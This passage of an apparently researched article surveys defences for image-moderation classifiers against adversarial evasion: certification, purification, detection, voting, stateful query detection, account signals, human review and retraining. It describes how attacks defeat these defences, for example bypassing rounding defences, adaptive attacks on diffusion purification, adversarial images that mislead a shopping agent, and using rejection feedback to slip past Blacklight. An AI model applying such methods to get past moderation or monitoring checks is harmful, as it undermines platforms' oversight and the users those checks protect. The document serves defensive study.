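|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
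| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certifying one ImageNet photo took 110 seconds on a graphics card. A site with a million uploads a day would need almost 1,300 such cards to certify them all. Without a certificate, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, so two cards would be enough. With so few copies, the vote was too close to decide for 12% of photos, and the classifier gave no answer for them. An attacker can cause such near-ties, but a moderation system can send undecided photos to a reviewer.

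A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. If a filter wrongly rates an unaltered nude photo as harmless, smoothing may certify the mistake. A certified "harmless" rating means that the filter would give the same rating to every version of the photo within the radius, so the sender cannot have started with a photo the filter would catch and altered it by less than the radius.

According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended smoothing to certify regions of other shapes but have also proved negative results about it. Cohen and colleagues themselves showed that their radius cannot be improved when only these probabilities are known about f.

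### Why many defences failed their second test

If a defence has no certificate, its developer can report only that a particular attack found no input that fools the model. Defensive distillation seemed effective only because the first attacks on it were weak, and other defences later failed in similar ways.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named the general problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the classifier runs. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the measured slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Inputs that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can search for them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were absent, then restoring it to check whether the altered image works. If a defence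 adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

One warning sign is that an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds where PGD fails. An attacker who knows the whole model can do anything an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one must be weak.

An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a particular defence. Developers increasingly tried such attacks on their own work, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that published defences still failed against more carefully designed adaptive attacks. A developer who has spent months on a defence may not be the best person to break it, and because an adaptive attack depends on the defence, no checklist can specify it in advance.

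AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a partial substitute. It runs four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose, so nobody can weaken it by accident. The four include improved versions of PGD and a black-box search. RobustBench applies it to every model it lists. Independent testing can make a large difference. On the site's leaderboard from late 2020, four published defences classified between 89% and 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but under AutoAttack they scored 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0%, hardly better than having no defence. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training scored 44.04%, close to the 46% they had reported.

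That consistency is a good reason to trust adversarial training more than most of its rivals. RobustBench also restricts which models it accepts, because AutoAttack can overrate a defence that merely makes gradients useless. Its operators concede that adaptive tests are valuable but say they take too much time and cannot be standardised. Developers may also build models to suit the test, so *RobustBench*, the paper behind the site, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to overrate a model.

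AutoAttack is still the standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Recent doubts are more about what it is applied to. *FastAT Benchmark* cites work showing that training on huge synthetic datasets can make robustness estimates too high, and the strongest CIFAR-10 models rely on such data. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the benchmark also marks some reasonable answers as errors, which would make the estimates too low, though not necessarily by the same amount.

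### Whether robustness is worth its price

A company that loses accuracy on every upload to resist an attack that rarely comes may end up with more errors than before. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this into a break-even rule. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then make equally many errors when

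A · p = z.

If the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model does more harm than good once its accuracy falls more than 0.95 percentage points lower, to below 94.05%.

The measured models fall well short of this. They also lose accuracy under attack, which the rule leaves out. If r is the robust model's accuracy on attacked inputs and a missed attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, it breaks even when

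p · k · r = (1 − p) · z.

For the best robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison, r is 62.1% and z, measured against the best ordinary model, is 12.2 points. If a missed attack and any other error are equally harmful, about 16% of all inputs would have to be attacks before the robust model became the better choice. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 2%. A fairer comparison, with an ordinary model of similar design, would lower both percentages, but few services are attacked nearly that often.

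Raff and colleagues also estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much compute as training an ordinary one. That is hard to reconcile with Bartoldson and colleagues' factor of nine per step unless the robust model is also much larger or trains on far more data. Raff and colleagues add that attackers with partial knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic tests, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge (the white-box case). They advise most companies to limit who can query the model and to check a random sample of its decisions.

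They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. They also make one for Cylance. Anyone could buy its antivirus program and study it at home, so they considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies. Proofpoint didn't need a more robust model because its other layers still worked. They also expect robustness to become more worthwhile as companies close the easier routes of attack.

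This argument is weaker for a social network, because its users adapt and p therefore depends on the defence. A trick that nobody knows about accounts for almost no uploads, but if it works and people share it, p can rise within days. Last quarter's estimate of p is therefore of little use for predicting p in the week after someone posts instructions.

Even so, p can stay small. Suppose a site receives a million photos a day, of which 1,000 are nude and 100 of those carry an overlay. A robust model that loses one percentage point of accuracy makes about 10,000 more errors a day and catches at most 100 more photos. It is worthwhile only if missing one of those photos is at least 100 times as bad as an ordinary error. If all 1,000 senders start using overlays, the required ratio falls to 10. The robust model would be hard to justify for nudity, where many of the extra errors would be removals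 of harmless photos. It is easier to justify for something like the Christchurch video, where Facebook caught 1.5 million copies in a day and each missed copy could do serious harm.

Making a model robust to the edits people actually make may reduce accuracy much less than the leaderboard suggests. Bunzel's losses come from models trained against the worst faint perturbation. Training on ordinary edits is a standard way to improve accuracy, and EfficientNet, the most resistant of the three networks in the AugLy test, was also the newest. If z is close to zero, even a small p justifies the training under Raff and colleagues' rule. Speed then matters more than the loss of accuracy. Raff and colleagues suggest that retraining every quarter can make old attacks stop working, but that is too slow for users who switch from dots to stripes within a week. With a library like AugLy, developers can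 generate thousands of striped photos for training as soon as reviewers have seen the first few.

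## Defences placed around the model

A platform can also add defences around the classifier. Before classification, software can clean the upload or check it for signs of alteration. The platform can also combine the outputs of several models and compare the upload with earlier ones. Later, it can check account histories, send uploads to human reviewers and retrain the classifier. Each of these defences takes time or causes extra mistakes, and attackers can adapt to all of them.

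### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning replaces C(x) with C(g(x)), where g is a program that processes every upload to try to destroy any perturbation while keeping the picture recognisable. Before the 2019 cases, researchers at Facebook tested five versions of g on ImageNet photos (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017, *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*). One cropped and rescaled the photo, another rounded its colours to fewer levels, and a third compressed it as a JPEG. The fourth kept a random half of the pixels and filled in the simplest picture that fitted them. The fifth rebuilt the photo from tiny patches of other, clean photos, so that none of the attacker's pixels remained.

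The classifier could get at most 76% of the photos right, and the attacks fooled it nearly every time when the photos were not cleaned. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops restored accuracy to 40–60%, and the two rebuilding methods restored it to 30–40%. However, the attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the cleaning step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks for the cleaning itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that accuracy under the strongest of the five defences fell to 0%, even at the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered.

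Later tests of compression gave similar results. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked an ImageNet classifier through the compression step. With JPEG, accuracy was 5.19% when each pixel value could change by up to 4 brightness levels, 0.24% at 8 levels and 0.01% at 16. Newer compression programs that fill in realistic detail did better, the best reaching 39.0%, 21.2% and 8.0% at these three sizes. When such a program fills in plausible leaves on a tree, it overwrites some of the attacker's noise and still produces a natural-looking picture. The figures for these programs may be too high, because the researchers' standard attack took only ten steps and they tried only one type of attack on the program that reached 39.0%.

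Many recent defences clean images with diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds noise to the upload to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove both. These defences are hard to test because they are random and computing gradients through them is slow. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robustness fell to 16.8% once the researchers controlled the randomness. According to *TARO* (2026), the DiffBreak attack, which makes smooth changes instead of fine noise, reduced two standard versions of this defence to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *TARO*'s own method kept 90.1%, but DiffBreak's designers aimed it at earlier defences, so an attack built for the new one may well do better.

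Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested protection for a shopping agent, a model that looks at a web page with five products and picks the one it has been asked for. The perturbations were closer to what a platform might face than the usual faint ones, although the task was not moderation. They could change a pixel by up to 64 brightness levels, and some were built to survive web compression. The table shows how often the agent chose correctly on 60 attacked pages and how much accuracy it lost on ordinary pages.

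| Cleaning method | Loss on ordinary pages | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. The diffusion method in the second row takes 1.05 seconds per run and averages four runs per page. At that speed, a site with a million uploads a day would need about 49 high-end graphics processors just for cleaning. When the researchers shrank pictures to the resolution the diffusion model works at, as some earlier methods do, accuracy on questions about text in photos fell by 35.7 points. A platform that cleaned uploads this way could lose the text of a hateful meme or the phone number in a drug advert.

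A dot or a grid needs different treatment, because compression and light smoothing don't remove it. Qu and Chan treat this as a segmentation problem, in which a program labels each pixel as part of the photo or part of the added pattern. They consider it crucial that the program also works on patterns that weren't in its training data, and report promising results on such patterns. The platform can then fill in the pixels the pattern covered or classify the photo without them. Filling them in makes the photo look more ordinary, but the new pixels are guessed from their surroundings and add no evidence about what the pattern hid.

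A classifier may not need a reconstructed picture if enough of the original shows through. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) trained networks on pixelated faces. The networks picked the right person out of 530 for 57% of heavily pixelated faces, compared with about 0.2% for random guessing. A nudity classifier trained on partly covered photos might likewise work from what remains visible. Users can respond with larger or more solid stickers, but these also hide more of what they want to show.

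### Detecting that an input has been altered

A detector is meant to recognise altered images so that the system can reject them rather than repair them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed that ten such detectors could be bypassed. Many missed altered images even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. Their developers had been mistaken about which properties are typical of adversarial examples.

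*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) states a more general difficulty in its title, and a short argument makes it plausible. Suppose a system accepts every original picture, and either rejects or correctly classifies any altered version within distance ε of an original. That system could be used to build a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 without rejecting anything. Given a picture altered by at most ε/2, the classifier would search within ε/2 of it for a version that the system accepts, and return the system's label for that version. The search always succeeds because the original lies within that distance. The label is correct because any version it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original.

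The search could take impossibly long, so this is not a practical way to build a classifier. But it means that a detector that made no mistakes would already contain most of what a robust classifier needs, and researchers have struggled to build robust classifiers.

A simpler objection in moderation is that most altered pictures are harmless. Halevy and colleagues point out that people manipulate media to make a post more compelling, and that a platform has to work out whether the manipulation is malicious. Suppose 100,000 of a million uploads carry a caption, sticker or frame, and 100 of those hide nudity. A perfect overlay detector would flag all 100,000, and 99.9% of them would be harmless. The detector is still useful if it only triggers a second step, such as masking the pattern and classifying the photo again. A user would have to make the alteration hard to find to avoid that second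 step.

### Letting several models vote

If three models each miss 10% of violating photos, a majority vote misses only 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they all miss the same photos. Altered photos bring the miss rate closer to 10% because adversarial examples transfer between models, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues' group of twelve networks did badly.

Cleaning programs may share weaknesses in the same way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses: One Breach Exposes the Family* (2026) reports that these programs rarely restore the original picture and mostly smooth the perturbation into a consistent direction. If several programs do this in similar ways, adding another protects less than its individual test results suggest.

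Models that use different evidence should help more. A seller can distort a photo of a gun, but a second model may detect the sale from the caption and a third from the contact details. If the platform acts whenever any of the three flags a post, the attacker has to fool all of them. But if each model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts and these errors are independent, together they wrongly flag about 0.3%, and running them takes roughly three times the computation of running one.

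Voting can also reduce the damage that a random cleaning method does to ordinary pictures. In Lin and colleagues' test on photos containing text, a single diffusion run lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on average, while voting over 20 runs lowered it by 4.0 points. The 20 runs would take about 28 seconds per photo.

### Spotting a search in progress

The attacks on hidden models send many slightly different versions of one picture. Each query may look harmless alone, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed recording each account's queries and looking for near copies among them. This early detector banned an account after detecting an attack, which left it vulnerable to attackers with several accounts.

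*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries from all accounts. The software rounds each picture's brightness values coarsely, which usually removes tiny changes, and cuts the result into overlapping segments. It combines each segment with a secret value and turns it into a code that is hard to reverse. Up to 50 of these codes form the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier query, the software rejects the new query.

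Media matching also uses fingerprints, but it needs a known banned item for comparison, whereas Blacklight needs only an earlier query. Blacklight can therefore interrupt an attacker's search even when the classifier has not recognised a violation in the picture.

In tests with five attacks on four image classifiers, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 2 to 7 queries, or 19 to 48 for the slower Boundary Attack. When the software rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. With its standard settings, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. A million fingerprints take up only about 2 gigabytes. The software clears its stored fingerprints regularly, for example once a day. An attacker could wait for each reset, but the fastest successful attack would then take about three years.

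These results did not hold against an attack designed for the defence. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, noticed that an attacker can learn something from each rejection about how similar two queries can be before the defence rejects them. Their method uses this feedback to keep later queries far enough apart. Against each of the four defences they tested, including Blacklight, at least one attack had a success rate of 99% or more.

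Blacklight still forced attackers to make more queries. One attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier needed about 1,500 instead of 900. On paid services, though, the extra queries would cost only $1 to $18. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks needed an average of 2 to 21 accounts against the early detector that banned accounts.

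In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use the classifier's scores, as well as the similarity between queries, to detect attacks. Frames from a security camera look alike, so a similarity check may mistake them for an attack. An attacker, however, bases each query on the answers to earlier ones, which leaves a pattern in the order of the scores. Their system first collects similar queries, using randomness that it hides from the attacker, and then looks for this pattern. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another recent detector. It also withstood Feng and colleagues' method.

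Even a false alarm rate of 6% may be too high for a large service. If the rate held for a million harmless sequences, the system would flag 60,000 of them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that comparing single queries causes false alarms because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. On a social network, for example, thousands of people may upload versions of the same viral picture.

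Query detection is most useful for a paid service that answers thousands of automated requests. It does nothing against someone who computes a perturbation on a substitute model and uploads the result once. It also would not find 50 people who each draw the same grid on a different nude photo, because their uploads have little in common apart from the grid.

### Who posts, and how others respond

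Changing a photo's pixels does not change the account that posts it. Halevy and colleagues suggest using the account's past violations, its links to coordinated groups, and other users' reactions to the post. Different reactions to the same picture can reveal its purpose. Similarly, the replies to a carefully neutral message may be more useful to a text classifier than the message itself.

Facebook's *TIES* (temporal interaction embeddings, 2020) learns from such behaviour over time. It converts the sequence of interactions around an account or post into a list of numbers. Fake accounts and hateful posts attract different interactions from ordinary ones, so these numbers can be used to identify violations directly or to improve an existing classifier. The disadvantage is that people see the post before enough interactions accumulate.

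Another defence is to find abusive accounts before they do harm. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes a Facebook system for detecting abusive accounts that have passed simpler, rule-based checks. The system extracts features for every account in the social graph, the network of connections between users. A neural network condenses these features, and a separate classifier for each type of abuse, such as spam or fake accounts, gives a yes-or-no result. But the system can learn only from abuse that people can observe and label, so a new kind of abuse has to do some harm before the training data include it.

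Attackers can hijack established accounts, buy old ones or behave normally for a while. Nearly half of the advertisers' accounts in Yuan and colleagues' study had been hijacked. Halevy and colleagues describe pages that post harmless material until they have a loyal following, then switch to content that breaks the rules. Account signals can also hurt honest users, particularly those who are new, have few connections or share a group with offenders.

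A platform can make some evasions less profitable by making certain searches harder, since many illegal sales begin with a search. A seller whose disguised advert gets past every image classifier still needs buyers to find it. If the seller adds a clear description to help them, a text classifier can check it.

### Lower thresholds and human reviewers

A platform that discovers an evasion can respond immediately by lowering the classifier's threshold. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of a million uploads break the rules. Before the evasion, the classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless uploads. The evasion cuts detection to 60%. Lowering the threshold restores detection to 95% but raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%.

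| Situation | Violations missed | Harmless uploads flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evasion | 50 | 999 | 49% |
| Evasion, old threshold | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| Evasion, lower threshold | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |

The lower threshold catches 350 more violations and flags 8,991 more harmless uploads, or about 26 for each additional violation. If the platform removed every upload that scored above this threshold, more than nine in ten removals would be mistakes.

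The company can instead keep the old threshold for automatic removal and send uploads that score between the old and new thresholds to reviewers. That queue would hold 9,341 uploads, of which 350 break the rules. If two reviewers spend 30 seconds each on every upload, the work takes about 156 hours a day and requires roughly 20 people on eight-hour shifts. Many companies with a million uploads a day can afford this, but a network with a billion would need about 20,000 people for one evasion in one category.

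Account signals can make the queue much shorter. Suppose 2% of uploads come from suspicious-looking accounts, and those uploads include 600 of the 1,000 violations. If the lower threshold applies only to those 20,000 uploads, it catches 210 more violations and flags about 175 more harmless uploads. That is fewer than one false flag per additional catch instead of 26, although 190 of the evasions still get through. The estimate assumes that photos from suspicious accounts score like everyone else's.

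Human review is a strong defence against visible overlays because a person can usually recognise a naked body under a grid. Faint perturbations hinder reviewers even less because people barely notice them. But reviewers see only posts that a classifier flags or users report, so they won't see a post that scores low enough and has a friendly audience. An attacker with many accounts could also fill the review queue with borderline but harmless posts.

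Human reviewers are not always better than software. Halevy and colleagues show two similar-looking photos, one of marijuana and one of fried broccoli, and note that computer vision can tell them apart, while people may struggle to. Whether a post breaks the rules can also depend on its author's intent, which even a trained reviewer may be unable to judge. Because such cases are hard even without evasion, a platform may want several reviewers to agree before it removes a post.

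In early testing, Meta's newer AI systems reportedly made fewer mistakes than people in identifying adult sexual solicitation. Using such systems for the second review would cut its cost considerably but also remove part of the protection. An alteration that gets past the first model may also get past the second, but it is much less likely to get past a person.

### Retraining before a trick spreads

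Once reviewers have found and labelled some altered posts, developers can generate more examples of the same edit, train the classifier on these and older data, and test it before release. They can also take examples from the routine samples that platforms use to estimate prevalence.

The new data must also include harmless altered pictures. If every dotted photo in the training set is nude, the classifier may learn that dots mean nudity and flag polka-dot dresses. Developers also have to retest old evasions, since an update can leave them working or bring them back.

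Fixing an evasion quickly matters because users copy tricks that work. Suppose ten people upload photos with a new overlay on the first day, and the number of such uploads doubles every day. A fix at the end of the third day comes after 70 uploads, while a fix a week later comes after 10,230, about 146 times as many. Growth would slow eventually, but a late fix would still come after most people who want to use the trick have heard of it.

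Even a daily model update is slow compared with the spread of a single post. *Detecting Malicious Content on Facebook* (2015) stresses detection at the moment of posting because content can reach thousands of users within seconds. A platform therefore needs temporary measures that take effect sooner than a new model. It can add each altered copy it finds to its media-matching database. It can also lower the review threshold for uploads that contain the new pattern, or limit their spread until someone has checked them. Developers can withdraw these measures once the retrained classifier is ready.

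People who evade a classifier on purpose can change their method again after the platform retrains it. Halevy and colleagues distinguish them from the many users who break the rules by accident and stop when the platform tells them. After a successful update, the remaining evasions may therefore come from a smaller and more determined group. The update is still worthwhile if that group takes longer to find a new method than the platform takes to respond to it.

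### How much secrecy helps

Lin and colleagues' experiment gives a rough measure of how much a defence depends on secrecy. With JPEG cleaning, the shopping agent chose correctly on 40.0% of attacked pages when the attacker did not know about the cleaning and on 8.3% when the attacker did, so about four fifths of its accuracy under attack depended on secrecy. With the stronger diffusion method, the difference was only 8.4 percentage points.

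A platform can't keep everything secret, because it has to respond to uploads. Feng and colleagues learned enough from Blacklight's rejections to avoid them, without knowing beforehand which defence was running. A social network also reveals information when it tells users it has removed their posts, but they need to know this to appeal.

Some secrets are easier to protect because the platform can replace them. Blacklight generates a new secret value each time it clears its store, so a leaked value is soon useless. If the design of the whole classifier leaks, the company may need months to replace it. Even keeping such secrets does little against the overlays of 2019, since a user can draw a grid on a photo without knowing anything about the classifier and then see whether it worked.
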